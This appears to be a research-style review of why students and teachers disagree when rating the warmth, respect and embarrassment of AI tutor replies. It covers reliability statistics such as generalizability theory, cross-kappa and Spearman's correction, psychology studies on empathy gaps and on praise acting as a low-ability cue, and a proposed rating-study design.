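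Among the relatedness statements, "I really liked the tutor" and "The tutor cares about me" showed the largest gaps. In interviews, 11 students questioned whether an AI could offer genuine connection or care. Other students felt more pressure to avoid mistakes when they thought a person was watching. An AI label could therefore make a reply seem both colder and less embarrassing, which would seem contradictory to anyone who averaged the two qualities into one score.

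People don't always favour feedback labelled as human. Vu and colleagues cite one team that found more trust in feedback labelled as AI, and another that found higher ratings for competence and goodwill when the grader was presented as human.

What people have heard about a model also affects how they rate it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people work with one of six models after reading a description that was accurate, too flattering or too modest. Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated it 0.43 standard deviations higher for usefulness and ease of use, and 0.66 higher for intelligence, than people who had read the modest one. The gaps narrowed over three tasks but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on the actual model, not the description.

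A teacher who has read about the failures of AI tutors and a student who uses one every night could easily bring different expectations to the same reply. If every reply comes from a model and everyone knows it, a general prejudice in one group shifts that group's scores without changing how it ranks the models. The prejudice can also change the ranking if the group suspects that only some replies come from a machine. For example, students might recognize a stock phrase from one model and mark the reply down, while teachers take the phrase for ordinary politeness.

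### Splitting a score into its parts

Statisticians can separate several of these influences by treating each score as a sum:

score = mean + reply + group + reply-by-group + rater + error.

The *mean* is the average of all the scores. The *reply* term is how far a reply's score, averaged over both groups, is above or below that mean. The *group* term is how much higher or lower one group scores everything, which is a difference in level. The *reply-by-group* term is how much a group raises or lowers a particular reply's score beyond its usual generosity or harshness. This term includes both differences in effect and differences in ranking.

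Applying the equation to the invented scores for replies A and B from the opening section gives these values:

| Kind of disagreement | Reply | Group | Reply-by-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in level | ±0.50 | ±0.40 | 0 |
| Difference in effect | ±0.30 | 0 | ±0.20 |
| Difference in ranking | ±0.15 | ±0.05 | ±0.35 |

In the last row, students gave reply A an average of 4.0 and reply B 5.0, while teachers gave them 4.8 and 4.4. The overall mean is 4.55. Reply B averages 4.70 across the groups, 0.15 above the mean (the reply term), and students average 4.50 across the replies, 0.05 below it (the group term). Adding both terms to the mean gives an expected student score of 4.65 for B. The students' actual score was 5.0, so the reply-by-group term is +0.35. With two replies and two groups, the groups rank the replies in opposite orders when the reply-by-group term is larger in size than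 the reply term. When it is smaller, they prefer the same reply, but by different margins.

The *rater* term is how harshly one person scores in general compared with the rest of their group. It cancels out when the same people score both replies, but adds noise when different people do. The *error* term covers everything else, including careless clicks, passing moods and, unless some raters score the same reply twice, an individual's lasting dislike of a particular reply.

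*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) is a tutorial on this approach, known as generalizability theory. In its simulated data, three language models score 120 pieces of writing, with four wordings of the instructions and five repeats of each combination. Repeats of the same combination agree closely, at .91 to .94. But the reliability of a single score is only .74 when the calculation allows for a change of model or wording, mostly because the models disagree about which pieces are better. Similarly, teachers on a panel could agree closely with one another and give the same scores a month later, while students ranked the replies differently.

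Kishore also shows how imprecise the method is when there are few categories. The estimate of how much the three models vary in severity is 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Students and teachers are only two groups, so an analyst should compare them directly rather than treat them as a sample of all possible groups. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) takes this approach to human and AI raters of student writing.

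In lme4, the statistical package that Kishore uses, an analyst could write the model for students and teachers as

`score ~ group + (1|reply) + (1|reply:group) + (1|rater)`

The output includes a variance for the reply term and another for the reply-by-group term. If these were 0.16 and 0.09, the correlation between the groups' underlying scores would be 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.09) = 0.64, assuming those scores vary equally in both groups.

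### Agreement within a group and across groups

Low agreement between students and teachers is weak evidence of a real difference between the groups if teachers also disagree with one another. In *Partnering with AI* (Scholz, Singla and colleagues, 2025), eight computer science teachers in Germany rated replies from a system built on GPT-4o for pedagogical soundness, not warmth or respect. One teacher's ratings averaged 3.20 out of 5 and another's averaged 4.61, but those two teachers had seen different sets of replies, so part of the gap could come from the replies.

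The researchers also calculated a disagreement score from 0 to 1 for teachers who had seen the same replies. It was between 0.40 and 0.50 for pedagogical soundness, and between 0.55 and 0.75 when teachers compared the reply with the feedback they would have given. The higher scores are unsurprising because each teacher's own feedback sets a different standard.

Some of the disagreement was clearly sincere. Two teachers disagreed about whether the term "stack overflow" was too advanced for pupils. One teacher welcomed a hint that revealed a missing calculation, while a colleague thought it gave away too much. If Scholz and colleagues had also asked a few pupils, the average difference between pupils and teachers could have depended heavily on which teachers took part.

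The natural next step is to compare agreement within each group with agreement across the groups. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, divide one by the other:

group association = agreement within the group / agreement with people outside it.

One way to check whether group membership affects ratings is to divide the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 suggests that membership makes no difference. In one study, 104 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and their agreement was measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. White men scored 0.218 among themselves and 0.173 with everyone else, a ratio of 1.26. Asian women scored 0.073 and 0.134, a ratio of 0.54, so they agreed with outsiders more than with one another. Agreement was low both within and between groups, and most of the disagreement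 was unrelated to the groups.

Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test to find out whether a ratio could be due to chance. For students and teachers, an analyst would keep each person's ratings together, shuffle the labels "student" and "teacher" among the raters, and recalculate the ratio. After several thousand shuffles, the analyst can see how often random groups produce a ratio as extreme as the real one. The test remains valid even though one person's ratings are not independent of each other.

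The ratio can mislead when one group rates more consistently than the other. Suppose two students' ratings of the same replies correlate at 0.15 on average, and two teachers' at 0.25. If students and teachers held the same underlying views, a student's ratings and a teacher's would correlate at about √(0.15 × 0.25) = 0.19. The ratio would then be about 1.3 for teachers and 0.8 for students, making teachers appear to have a distinct perspective when they were only more consistent.

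Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, offer a measure that avoids this problem. It starts with pairs of ratings, one from each group:

κₓ = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

Observed disagreement is the average squared difference between a student's score and a teacher's score for the same reply. Expected disagreement is the same average when the two scores can belong to any two replies. Cross-kappa is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It is 0 when the groups agree no more than chance and 1 when every student and teacher agree on every reply. Dividing cross-kappa by the square root of the product of the two within-group agreements adjusts for disagreement within each group.

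They tested the measure on four million judgements of facial expressions, from raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur who had watched the same videos. For "contentment", agreement was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur but −0.03 between them. Raters in each city had a consistent idea of what contentment looks like, but that idea differed between the two cities. For "awe", raters in Mexico City and Budapest agreed at only 0.08, but most of this apparent conflict was noise. Agreement within each city was just 0.12, and adjusting for that raised the figure between the cities to 0.69.

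Cross-kappa falls when one group scores higher on average than the other, even if both rank everything identically. Suppose the two groups' scores have equal spread, and the correlation between an individual in one group and an individual in the other is 0.20. Cross-kappa is then 0.20 if the groups have the same average, and 0.13 if their averages are one standard deviation apart. Anyone who only wants to know which reply each group prefers should subtract each group's average from its scores before calculating cross-kappa.

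### A worked correction for unreliability

A project usually compares group averages and not individuals, and averages are steadier. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over *k* raters when the reliability of a single rater is *r*:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Kishore's simulated human raters show how quickly this rises, from .69 for one rater to .87 for the average of three.

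Suppose 20 students and 5 teachers score each reply in a set for respect, and the reliability of a single rater is 0.15 for students and 0.25 for teachers, as before.

- Students: 20 × 0.15 / (1 + 19 × 0.15) = 3.00 / 3.85 = 0.78.
- Teachers: 5 × 0.25 / (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 1.25 / 2.00 = 0.63.

The students' averages are more reliable than the teachers', even though each student is less reliable than each teacher, because there are four times as many students.

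Noise in the averages weakens the correlation between the groups. It makes each group's averages more spread out but, if it is independent, does not make the two sets rise and fall together. The psychologist Charles Spearman's correction of 1904 reverses the effect:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(student reliability × teacher reliability).

Here the divisor is √(0.78 × 0.63), or about 0.70, which is also the highest correlation to expect if students and teachers held identical views. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.45 by 0.70 gives 0.64, which suggests that some of the disagreement is real. If the observed correlation were 0.70, the result would be about 1, and noise alone could explain all the disagreement.

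If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation can be converted into the share of reply pairs that the two groups would rank in opposite order. With a true correlation of 0.64, students and teachers would prefer different replies in about 28% of randomly chosen pairs. If their views were identical but noise lowered the observed correlation to 0.70, their averages would still point in opposite directions for about 25% of pairs. A list of replies on which the two groups' averages conflict is therefore poor evidence of real disagreement by itself.

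The problem is worse with fewer raters. If the reliabilities in this example applied to the data from Handa's team, the correlation between the groups could reach only about 0.5, even if ten students and two teachers rated every reply. Students and teachers who agreed completely would then still rank about a third of reply pairs in opposite orders by chance.

A corrected correlation near 1 rules out only large differences in ranking. Teachers could still score every reply a point lower than students do, or spread their scores half as widely, because neither difference changes the correlation.

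### Assumptions and uncertainty

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that the raters in a group are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. Twenty students from one class are not a random sample. If their teacher has taught them all to dislike a certain phrase, they will agree for a reason that doesn't apply to students elsewhere, and the formula will overstate how well their average represents students in general. Wong and colleagues give a similar warning about graduate students who share an office.

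Spearman's correction also assumes that the students' errors are unrelated to the teachers'. Showing everyone the replies in the same order would break this assumption. If everyone reads the same rude reply just before reply A, A may seem kinder to both groups by contrast. This shared error raises the correlation between the two groups' ratings and hides some of their disagreement.

Reliability also depends on which replies the raters see. Raters will look reliable if half the replies are insulting and half are kind, but much less reliable if all the replies come from two polished tutoring products. An analyst who uses the reliability from the first set to correct a correlation from the second will correct too little and overestimate the disagreement.

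Even when all the assumptions hold, the corrected figure can be very uncertain. The table gives approximate 95% ranges for the example, assuming the replies are independent and the reliabilities are known exactly.

| Observed correlation | Corrected correlation | Range with 100 replies | Range with 30 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.15 to 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.84 to 1.13 | 0.65 to 1.21 |

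With 30 replies, an observed correlation of 0.45 is compatible with anything from almost no agreement to complete agreement. With 100 replies, it points to a real difference. A true correlation can't exceed 1, but the correction can produce upper limits above 1 when the observed correlation is high by luck or the reliability estimates are too low. Rounding those limits down to 1 without comment would hide how rough the estimate is.

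The reliabilities are uncertain too. An observed correlation of 0.45 would correct to 0.79 if the single-rater reliabilities were 0.10 for students and 0.15 for teachers, but to 0.58 if they were 0.20 and 0.35. One way to combine both kinds of uncertainty is to resample the replies and raters many times, repeat the whole calculation on each sample and report the spread of the results.

The correction estimates how much two groups differ across a whole set of replies. It can't identify which replies they differ on or make an unreliable average more reliable, both of which require more ratings.

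### A design for a clean comparison

A fairer comparison would start with messages from real students and send each one to both models. Nobody should select replies for being good or bad, because that changes both the reliability and the apparent agreement. The student raters should be about the same age as the students who wrote the messages.

Students and teachers would both respond to the same statement, such as "Most students in this class would feel embarrassed by this reply." Students would also answer for themselves. Analysts could then compare the two groups' opinions about the same thing and check both against the students' own answers. Warmth, respect and shame would each need at least three statements, so that analysts could test whether the statements work the same way for both groups.

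Every rater should get the same information about who wrote the replies. If the product will be an AI tutor, it is simplest to tell all raters that an AI tutor wrote the replies and leave out the names of the models. After finishing all their ratings, raters could report what they had heard about AI tutors and whether they thought they recognised a particular model.

Researchers can also use the Spearman–Brown formula to plan how many raters to recruit. With the reliabilities in the example, they would need 23 students or 12 teachers per reply to reach a reliability of 0.80. Sixty messages and two models make 120 replies. If each rater scores both replies to six of the messages, the study needs 230 students and 120 teachers. That is fewer people than Handa's team recruited, because each would rate 12 replies instead of four. Younger children would need several sittings.

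Having the same person score both replies to a message removes that person's general harshness from the comparison. It may also exaggerate small differences that a student would never notice in ordinary use, so the two replies should appear well apart and in random order. Raters should get overlapping sets of messages so that the analyst can tell a harsh rater from a weak set of replies. Repeating a few replies would show how much a rater's scores vary for the same reply.

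Before collecting ratings, the team should decide how much the gap between student and teacher scores must vary from reply to reply to affect its choice of model. If the two groups then prefer different models, new raters from each group should score the same replies. If the disagreement arose by chance from which raters were picked, it will probably shrink or disappear the second time.

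## How a teacher's prediction differs from a student's reaction

Even when students and teachers answer the same question about the same reply, students report how they expect to feel, while teachers predict how someone else, usually decades younger, will feel. Psychologists have studied how people make such predictions, and some experiments deal with embarrassment.

### Predicting another person's embarrassment

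Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2005), in *The illusion of courage in social predictions*, argue that people predict someone else's emotional reaction in two steps. They imagine how they would react, then adjust for how different they think the other person is. In the first step, calm people underestimate how much an emotion would affect them, which psychologists call an *empathy gap*. In the second, people tend to believe that others fear embarrassment less than they do, partly because others hide that fear.

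The researchers tested this idea on 174 undergraduates in a lecture. About half received a real offer of $5 to mime something in front of the class, such as a blender or a willow tree. The rest only imagined the offer. All of them stated the least money they would perform for, said whether they would do it for $5, and predicted how students with the real offer would answer. In a second experiment, 270 undergraduates considered dancing alone on stage for a minute to "Super Freak".

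| | Imagined offer: own answer | Imagined offer: prediction for others | Real offer: own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price to mime | $11.24 | $8.57 | $19.61 |
| Would mime for $5 | 31% | 43% | 15% |
| Lowest price to dance | $21.07 | $12.71 | $52.88 |
| Would dance for $5 | 31% | 36% | 8% |

Students who only imagined the offer greatly overestimated other people's courage. Those who faced it themselves predicted better but were still too optimistic. In the dancing experiment, the students who faced the offer expected others to ask for $19.22. The paper also reports that they expected 31% of others to dance, but this is apparently a misprint, because the reported significance test matches 16%. The improvement was smaller and less certain for miming.

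The dancing data also support the idea that people predict others' reactions by starting from their own. Students' predictions of other people's prices closely followed their own prices, but had no detectable link with how much they thought the others worried about being judged. Similarly, a teacher might know that teenagers worry about their classmates' opinions, but still predict a student's reaction from how the reply would feel to a confident adult.

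Students who received the real offer thought less about the money than students who only imagined the offer, but both groups thought about being judged about equally. Similarly, an embarrassed student may pay less attention to the explanation that a calm teacher admires in a reply.

These experiments tested how students predict other students' decisions, not how teachers predict students' feelings. Teachers have seen many more students take correction, which could make them better at predicting how a student will feel. But if students hide their embarrassment, teachers may learn less from this experience than it seems. For example, when a student says "okay" and looks down at the page, the teacher has little reason to revise a mistaken prediction.

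### Estimates of social pain

Loran Nordgren, Kasia Banas and Geoff MacDonald found a similar gap for the pain of rejection, and one of their five experiments involved teachers. Kellogg Insight's *Downplaying Social Pain* (2011), an article from Nordgren's business school, describes the research. Participants played an online ball-tossing game, supposedly with two other people, but a computer controlled both of the other players. Some participants received the ball a third of the time, and others a tenth of the time.

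The players then rated how they would feel in several unpleasant situations. On an 11-point scale, excluded players rated social rejections, such as not being invited to a friend's party, at 4.6 on average, compared with 3.7 among included players, according to Live Science's *'Empathy Gap'*. The two groups gave similar ratings to a bad grade, a spider in the bed and a stolen wallet. In another experiment, the researchers told some included players that they had scored below average on a test of memory and intelligence. This different kind of unpleasant experience did not raise their ratings of rejection.

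The middle school teachers played the same game and then read about a boy, Roger, bullying his classmate Anna. He mocked her weight by shouting "earthquake" as she passed. Teachers who had been excluded in the game rated Anna's pain higher than the included teachers did and wanted the school to give her more support. They also recommended a harsher punishment for Roger, averaging 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.8 for the included teachers.

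Anna was fictional, so nobody could compare the teachers' estimates with her own account. The experiment shows that teachers' recent experiences can change their estimates of a pupil's pain, but it doesn't show that calm teachers guess too low. In a different experiment, one person watched another being left out of the game. Observers underestimated the player's pain if they thought they were on a different team, but not if they thought they were on the same team.

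A teacher reading a classroom exchange might underestimate the student's discomfort if they identify with the speaker, but judge it well if they identify with the student.

### Telling teachers to imagine being the student

Asking teachers to put themselves in the student's place is an obvious remedy, but it may not work. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments in which this sort of instruction did not consistently help people understand others more accurately. About 68% of 336 online workers, given descriptions of several such tests, had predicted that it would.

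In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers' emotions from their faces, eyes or posture, or tried to spot fake smiles and lies. Those told to take the other person's perspective took longer and were slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the next nine, participants mostly predicted the tastes and opinions of a romantic partner or a new acquaintance. The instruction slightly increased their average error and made no reliable difference on two other measures of accuracy.

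One of those nine resembled a teacher giving feedback. In each pair of MBA students, one played a manager who expected a promotion and the other played a boss who had doubts. After a 20-minute appraisal, each estimated how likely the other thought the promotion was. The average errors for the two estimates were 21 and 22 percentage points without the instruction and 28 and 25 points with it, but neither increase was statistically significant.

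The instruction made people rely less on their own point of view, at least in a test designed to measure this, but they replaced it with something no more accurate. Van Boven and colleagues had also asked their students to take the perspective of people facing the real offer, and the students' predictions were still badly wrong.

In the last of the 25 experiments, people became more accurate when they could ask the other person directly. A rating guide that tells teachers to "imagine you are the student" therefore probably won't make their ratings a good substitute for students' ratings. Teachers might predict better after reading what students had said about similar replies, but their ratings would then no longer be an independent opinion.

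### Students' and teachers' views of the same teacher

There is much more evidence on how students and teachers judge a human teacher's behaviour over months of lessons. *Observational, student, and teacher perspectives on interpersonal teacher behavior* (Donker et al., 2021) reports ratings of 80 teachers by the teachers themselves, their students and outside observers. The ratings covered Agency (the teacher's influence over the class) and Communion (friendliness).

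The three sources agreed more about influence than about friendliness, the quality closest to warmth, but friendliness better predicted emotions, especially students' emotions. They may have agreed more about influence because it is easier to see. Anyone in the room can tell whether a class goes quiet when the teacher speaks, but judging friendliness involves guessing at intentions.

Karamane, Vatou and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing students’ and teachers’ perceptions about teachers’ interpersonal behaviour*, surveyed 43 Greek secondary teachers and 1,669 of their students in 85 classes. On average, teachers rated themselves higher than their students rated them, by 0.60 standard deviations on Communion and 0.41 on Agency. The standard deviation here measures how much the gap varied between classes.

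In more than half the classes, the teacher's and students' ratings of the teacher's Communion differed by more than the researchers' allowance for measurement error. The teacher gave the higher rating in about 78% of those classes, and the students did in the rest. Teachers rated themselves as more helpful and understanding than their students did, but there was no detectable average difference in their ratings of how confrontational or dissatisfied the teachers were.

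More experienced teachers' views of their own Agency were closer to their students' views, but the result for Communion (friendliness) was too uncertain to show whether experience helped. Karamane and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the gap between teachers' and students' views of cooperative behaviour widened with experience. In their own data, teachers with higher degrees were closer to their students on Communion.

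Class averages may not show disagreement about individual relationships. Paizan, Benbow and Titzmann (2024), in *Relationship quality in student-teacher-dyads*, asked 28 German teachers about each of their students and asked the students about the teacher, which produced 509 pairs of answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, teachers' ratings of whether the student would come to them for help averaged 4.31, while students' ratings averaged 3.64. Ratings of conflict averaged 1.57 for teachers and 2.75 for students.

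The correlation within pairs was only 0.11 for help and 0.26 for conflict, so teachers were not very good at telling which students felt close to them. Inconsistent questionnaire answers explain little of this. Spearman's correction, with the questionnaire's internal consistency as the reliability, raises the correlations to only about 0.13 and 0.34.

*Testing the effect of agreement and discrepancy* (Leroy, 2025) found even less agreement between 30 French mathematics teachers and 1,062 students aged about 11. Both groups rated how much the teacher offered choices, built confidence and tried to understand students. On average, teachers rated themselves about 4.0 out of 5, and students rated them just under 3.0. Teachers who gave themselves higher scores did not get detectably higher scores from their students (b = 0.02, p = .93).

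Leroy also rescaled both groups' scores to have the same average and spread, then counted two scores as agreeing if they were within half a standard deviation of each other. Only a quarter of the pairs agreed. If the scores followed bell curves and were unrelated, about 28% would agree by chance.

Students who felt more supported in December reported more motivation and confidence in mathematics the following June. Teachers' ratings of their own support had no detectable linear relationship with either outcome. Leroy reports worse outcomes when teachers rated their support higher than students did, but this seems mostly to reflect how supported the students felt. For girls' confidence, the coefficient was 0.45 for students' ratings and −0.05 for teachers', which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect of the discrepancy is the difference between those coefficients, so it comes almost entirely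 from the students' ratings.

### Two meanings of respect

Students and teachers may also disagree because they understand a word such as "respect" differently. Sparks (2016) reports in *One Key to Reducing School Suspension* that Jason Okonofua, a psychologist then at Stanford University, found that teachers often think of respect in terms of cooperation and compliance. For students, Okonofua said, it involves "a basic recognition of your humanity". That includes getting their names right, taking an interest in their perspective, not talking down to them and not embarrassing them in front of their peers. Sparks gives no figures for how common each view was.

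Students' idea of respect is close to the recognition respect described in the opening section, while teachers' idea seems to be at least partly about how students should treat a teacher. Asking whether "the teacher would treat students with respect" avoids some of the confusion by specifying who is respecting whom, but the groups could still look for different things in a reply. For example, a teacher might find "Check line two again and fix it before you go on" respectful because it is orderly and assumes the student can cope, while a student might notice that it shows no interest in why they wrote line two.

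Okonofua's account suggests checking whether students' scores for shame and respect are more closely related than teachers' scores. They should be if students regard public embarrassment as a form of disrespect and teachers don't.

Okonofua and colleagues later trained mathematics teachers at five Californian middle schools to respond to misbehaviour with more empathy. As part of the training, teachers heard students describe feeling respected when a teacher took the time to understand them. By the end of the year, the trained teachers' students were half as likely to have been suspended as the students of teachers in a control group. The training had other parts, so the students' accounts may not explain this difference, and suspension rates don't measure how well teachers predict feelings. But the training gave teachers information from students instead of relying only on the teachers'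 imagination, which fits the results of Eyal and colleagues.

### Why the gap may be smaller for written replies

In the Greek, German and French studies, teachers rated themselves, so self-flattery may account for part of the gap. Karamane and colleagues suggest that teachers may have described how they would like to behave or given socially acceptable answers. Paizan and colleagues think the pressure to give such answers may be stronger for teachers than for students, because a teacher's job is to handle all kinds of students. Teachers also know what they meant, so a teacher who meant a joke kindly may remember it as kind even if nobody laughed.

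The gap between teachers' predictions and students' reactions should be smaller for replies written by a stranger or a language model than in the classroom studies, because teachers have less to defend when they rate these replies and they see the same words as the students.

Self-flattery is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The observers in the study by Donker and colleagues had no reason to flatter the teachers, yet agreement among the three sources was weaker for friendliness than for influence. The teachers in Handa's study were rating other people's replies, and they still expected less embarrassment than students did.

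An empathy gap doesn't fully explain Handa's results either. Teachers underestimated embarrassment least for the unsupportive originals, and more as the wording became kinder. If they underestimated it because they were calm, we would expect the largest error for the most embarrassing replies. The question was about getting a problem wrong on the board, so teachers may have concentrated on the wording while students thought about their classmates, who would be there however kind the reply was. If so, the gap between teachers' predictions and students' reactions could be smaller for a tutoring program that students use alone.

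### Students' predictions of their own feelings

Students are also predicting their own reaction when they rate a reply that nobody has sent them. In the dancing experiment, undergraduates with a real offer wanted two and a half times as much money to dance as those who only imagined the offer. In a Carnegie Mellon University press release (2012) about later research, Van Boven said that even ample experience of predicting our own behaviour isn't enough to overcome the empathy gap.

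Still, in every row of the table, students who imagined the offer came closer to the real answers when they spoke for themselves than when they predicted for others. That is a reason to give a student's report more weight than a teacher's prediction, but the report is still not a measurement of real shame. A reply that students and teachers both rate as harmless could still hurt. The experiments involved performing for money, so we can't infer from them how far students misjudge their reactions to a written reply, or whether they always err in the same direction.

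Students asked to recall real replies may misremember how they felt. In one of Nordgren's experiments, people rated their mood immediately after the ball game and recalled it a week later. Included players remembered their mood accurately, while excluded players remembered feeling better than they had reported at the time. A student who answers a survey at the end of term may play down an embarrassing moment from the first week. Researchers would measure the reaction more accurately by asking students within minutes of receiving a reply to their own mistake.

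## When warm wording is read as disrespect

Even a teacher who is good at predicting students' feelings can misjudge a friendly reply, because friendly words can imply a low opinion of the student's ability. "Don't worry about this one" may be meant kindly, but a student can take it to mean that nobody expected a correct answer. Such a reply could score well for warmth but badly for respect. If teachers mostly notice the kindness and students the low expectations, the two groups will rate it differently.

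### How praise can imply low ability

Meyer and colleagues published the standard test of this idea in 1979. People read about two students with identical results. Both students pass an easy test, and the teacher praises only student A. Both fail a difficult test, and the teacher criticises only student B. When asked which student the teacher thinks is more able, many readers choose B.

Kaspar and Stelz (2013), in *The Paradoxical Effect of Praise and Blame*, set out the most widely tested explanation, which has four steps:

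1. Teachers usually praise effort and criticise a lack of it.
2. This teacher therefore seems to think that A tried hard and B did not.
3. If two people get the same result, the one who made less effort must have more ability.
4. The teacher therefore seems to think that B is more able.

Hofer still found the effect after telling readers that both students had worked equally hard, and in 1985 proposed an explanation with fewer steps. On this account, the teacher criticises B out of disappointment, having expected more, and praises A for doing better than expected.

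Sympathy can have the same effect. A teacher who thought a student had been lazy would probably be annoyed, so sympathy suggests that the teacher blames the poor work on something the student can't help, such as low ability. The University of Connecticut's *Avoid the Appearance of Unsolicited Help* summarises work by Sandra Graham and George Barker, who warned that sympathy after poor work, praise for an easy task and unrequested help can all act as "low-ability cues".

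Not everyone draws this conclusion. Kaspar and Stelz gave Meyer's story to 141 Germans aged 11 to 96. About 43% thought the teacher rated B's ability higher, 47% thought the teacher rated A's higher, and 10% saw no difference. Earlier studies had found the effect in 64% of people on average, though the figure varied widely between studies.

The split depended partly on why people thought the teacher had treated the students differently. Among those who mentioned only ability, 15 thought the teacher rated B higher and four thought A. Among those who mentioned only how much the teacher liked the students, 17 thought the teacher rated B higher and 32 thought A. Whichever student they thought the teacher considered more able, people on average thought the teacher liked A more. A reader can therefore believe that a teacher likes a student but has a low opinion of their ability, and a single score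 for "tone" would hide this.

Most of this research uses stories, but Kaspar and Stelz also describe Tacke and Linder's 1981 study of real lessons. Over twelve lessons, students who received no praise for their answers to memory questions came to rate their own memories more highly, while students who received praise for the same answers did not.

The effect also depends on the teacher knowing how able the students are, and on readers thinking that the teacher is comparing students with one another. An AI tutor may not meet these conditions. A student who opens a new tutoring program alone has little reason to think it knows their ability, and can't see what it tells anyone else. The inference seems more likely with a program that has followed the student's work for a term.

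### When children start to draw the inference

According to Kaspar and Stelz, children under nine don't show the effect, and it becomes steadily more common between 13 and 18. Younger children may not yet understand that someone who needs more effort to get the same result probably has less ability.

*Conceptions of ability and the interpretation of praise, blame, and material rewards* describes a test of that explanation with 79 American pupils in grades 4, 6 and 8 (about 9 to 14 years old). Pupils who understood the trade-off between effort and ability judged a child less able if the child was praised, rewarded or spared blame. But pupils often made these judgments without understanding the trade-off. Many thought the praised child usually did worse, which is closer to Hofer's explanation.

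Children seem to understand what unrequested help implies much earlier. Sierksma and Shutts (2025), in *The unintended negative consequences of help in childhood*, write that young children see receiving help as a sign of incompetence and know that other people do too. Graham and Barker found the first belief in American children as young as four.

Help can also change how children see themselves. In the experiments reported in *Here, let me do it for you* (Sierksma and Brummelman, 2025), children received the correct answer, a hint or no help. Those who received help felt less competent and liked the task less, although the effects were modest. Hints discouraged children about as much as answers did, although children disliked receiving answers more. This complicates the common advice that a tutor should give hints instead of solutions. In an Education Week opinion piece (2024), a researcher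 gives a version of that advice, arguing that correcting students' work for them can signal low expectations and that comments requiring them to revise it are more effective. Students who ask a tutoring program for help may react better than the children in the experiments, because they chose to ask.

The age pattern also affects who should rate replies. Handa's teenage raters may have found praise condescending when the younger children in the transcripts would have enjoyed it.

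### Comfort that lowers expectations

Rattan, Good and Dweck (2012), in *It's ok — Not everyone can be good at math*, studied both the people who give this kind of comfort and the students who receive it. They first had 95 undergraduates read an article presenting mathematical ability either as largely genetic or as something people can develop. Each undergraduate then imagined teaching a 12- or 13-year-old who had scored 65% on the first mathematics test of the year. Those who had read the genetic version were more willing to console the student, for example by explaining that some people aren't "math people". They averaged 3.70 on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 8 (extremely likely), compared with 2.62 in the other group. Both averages are below the midpoint of 4.5, so even those who had read the genetic version leaned against offering this kind of comfort.

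The researchers then surveyed 41 doctoral students in computer science, mathematics and statistics, nearly all of whom had taught undergraduates. Those who believed more strongly that mathematical ability is fixed were more likely to comfort a student who had failed one test, and expected less improvement from that student.

Rattan and colleagues asked 54 undergraduates to imagine getting 65% on a calculus test and then meeting the professor. In every version, the professor called the student talented in general, said "I really care" and offered to stay in touch. One group read only this. In the comforting version, the professor also said that not everyone is a "math person", promised to call on the student less in class and offered easier work. In the strategy version, the professor also suggested new study methods and a tutor, and promised harder work and more questions in class.

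| Students' answers | Comfort | Caring words only | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor thinks mathematical ability is fixed (1–6) | 4.73 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| Professor has high expectations and is invested in the student (1–7) | 3.86 | 4.68 | 5.69 |
| Student feels encouraged and motivated (1–7) | 3.33 | 4.45 | 5.26 |
| Final grade the student expects | about 71% | about 78% | about 81% |

The comforting version did significantly worse than both alternatives on every measure. All three versions included caring words, so those can't explain the difference. The consolation, the easier work or the promise not to call on the student must have caused it, but the professor offered them together, so we can't tell which mattered most.

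Nobody rated the professor's warmth or said how ashamed they would feel. The strategy version could easily have done worse on shame, because the extra demands that can make a reply respectful can also embarrass a struggling student, who may dread answering more questions in front of the class.

The experiment was also small, with about 18 students per version, all from one selective university. *Replication of Study 4 by Rattan, Good & Dweck* (Bonilla, 2025) outlines a plan to repeat it but includes no results.

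### Separating friendliness from expectations

A later experiment varied a professor's friendliness and beliefs independently. Washington State University's *Teachers’ growth mindset appears more important than warmth* describes how Makita White, Elizabeth Canning and a colleague showed each of 332 college students one of four descriptions of a statistics professor. The professor was either very friendly or stared blankly and made students nervous. The professor also said either that any student could learn the material or that some people have a natural gift for statistics.

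Students responded best to the friendly professor who thought anyone could learn. They preferred a cold professor with that belief to a friendly one who believed in natural gifts, and expected to feel more at home and do better in the cold professor's class. Friendliness still helped, so this result doesn't mean tutors should be cold. The ranking also depends on how strongly each description was worded. A cold professor who insulted students might have ranked below a friendly one who mentioned natural gifts.

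Few teachers are consistent about whether ability is fixed or can grow. In *Exploring Effects of Mixed Mindset Messages*, Muenks, Sievers and colleagues (2024) showed undergraduates emails that a professor might send after the first exam. Across three studies with 1,312 students, emails that mixed the two beliefs led students to expect less motivation and worse experiences than emails that only described ability as something that can grow. Mixed emails often led to worse expectations than emails that mentioned neither belief. Students' expectations worsened as the share of statements implying fixed ability rose to about 75%, then levelled off.

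A tutor's reply can also mix these messages, for example by praising a student's hard work and then calling them "a natural". One score for the whole reply would not show whether students and teachers reacted to different sentences.

### High standards and belief in the student

Teachers still have to tell students what is wrong with their work, and many put praise first to soften the criticism. *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014) summarises experiments by Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) in which college students read a White critic's comments on an essay they had written. Black students responded no better to criticism that began with praise than to criticism alone. They suspected less bias and felt more motivated when the critic explained that the comments reflected high standards and that the student could meet them. White students responded about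 the same either way.

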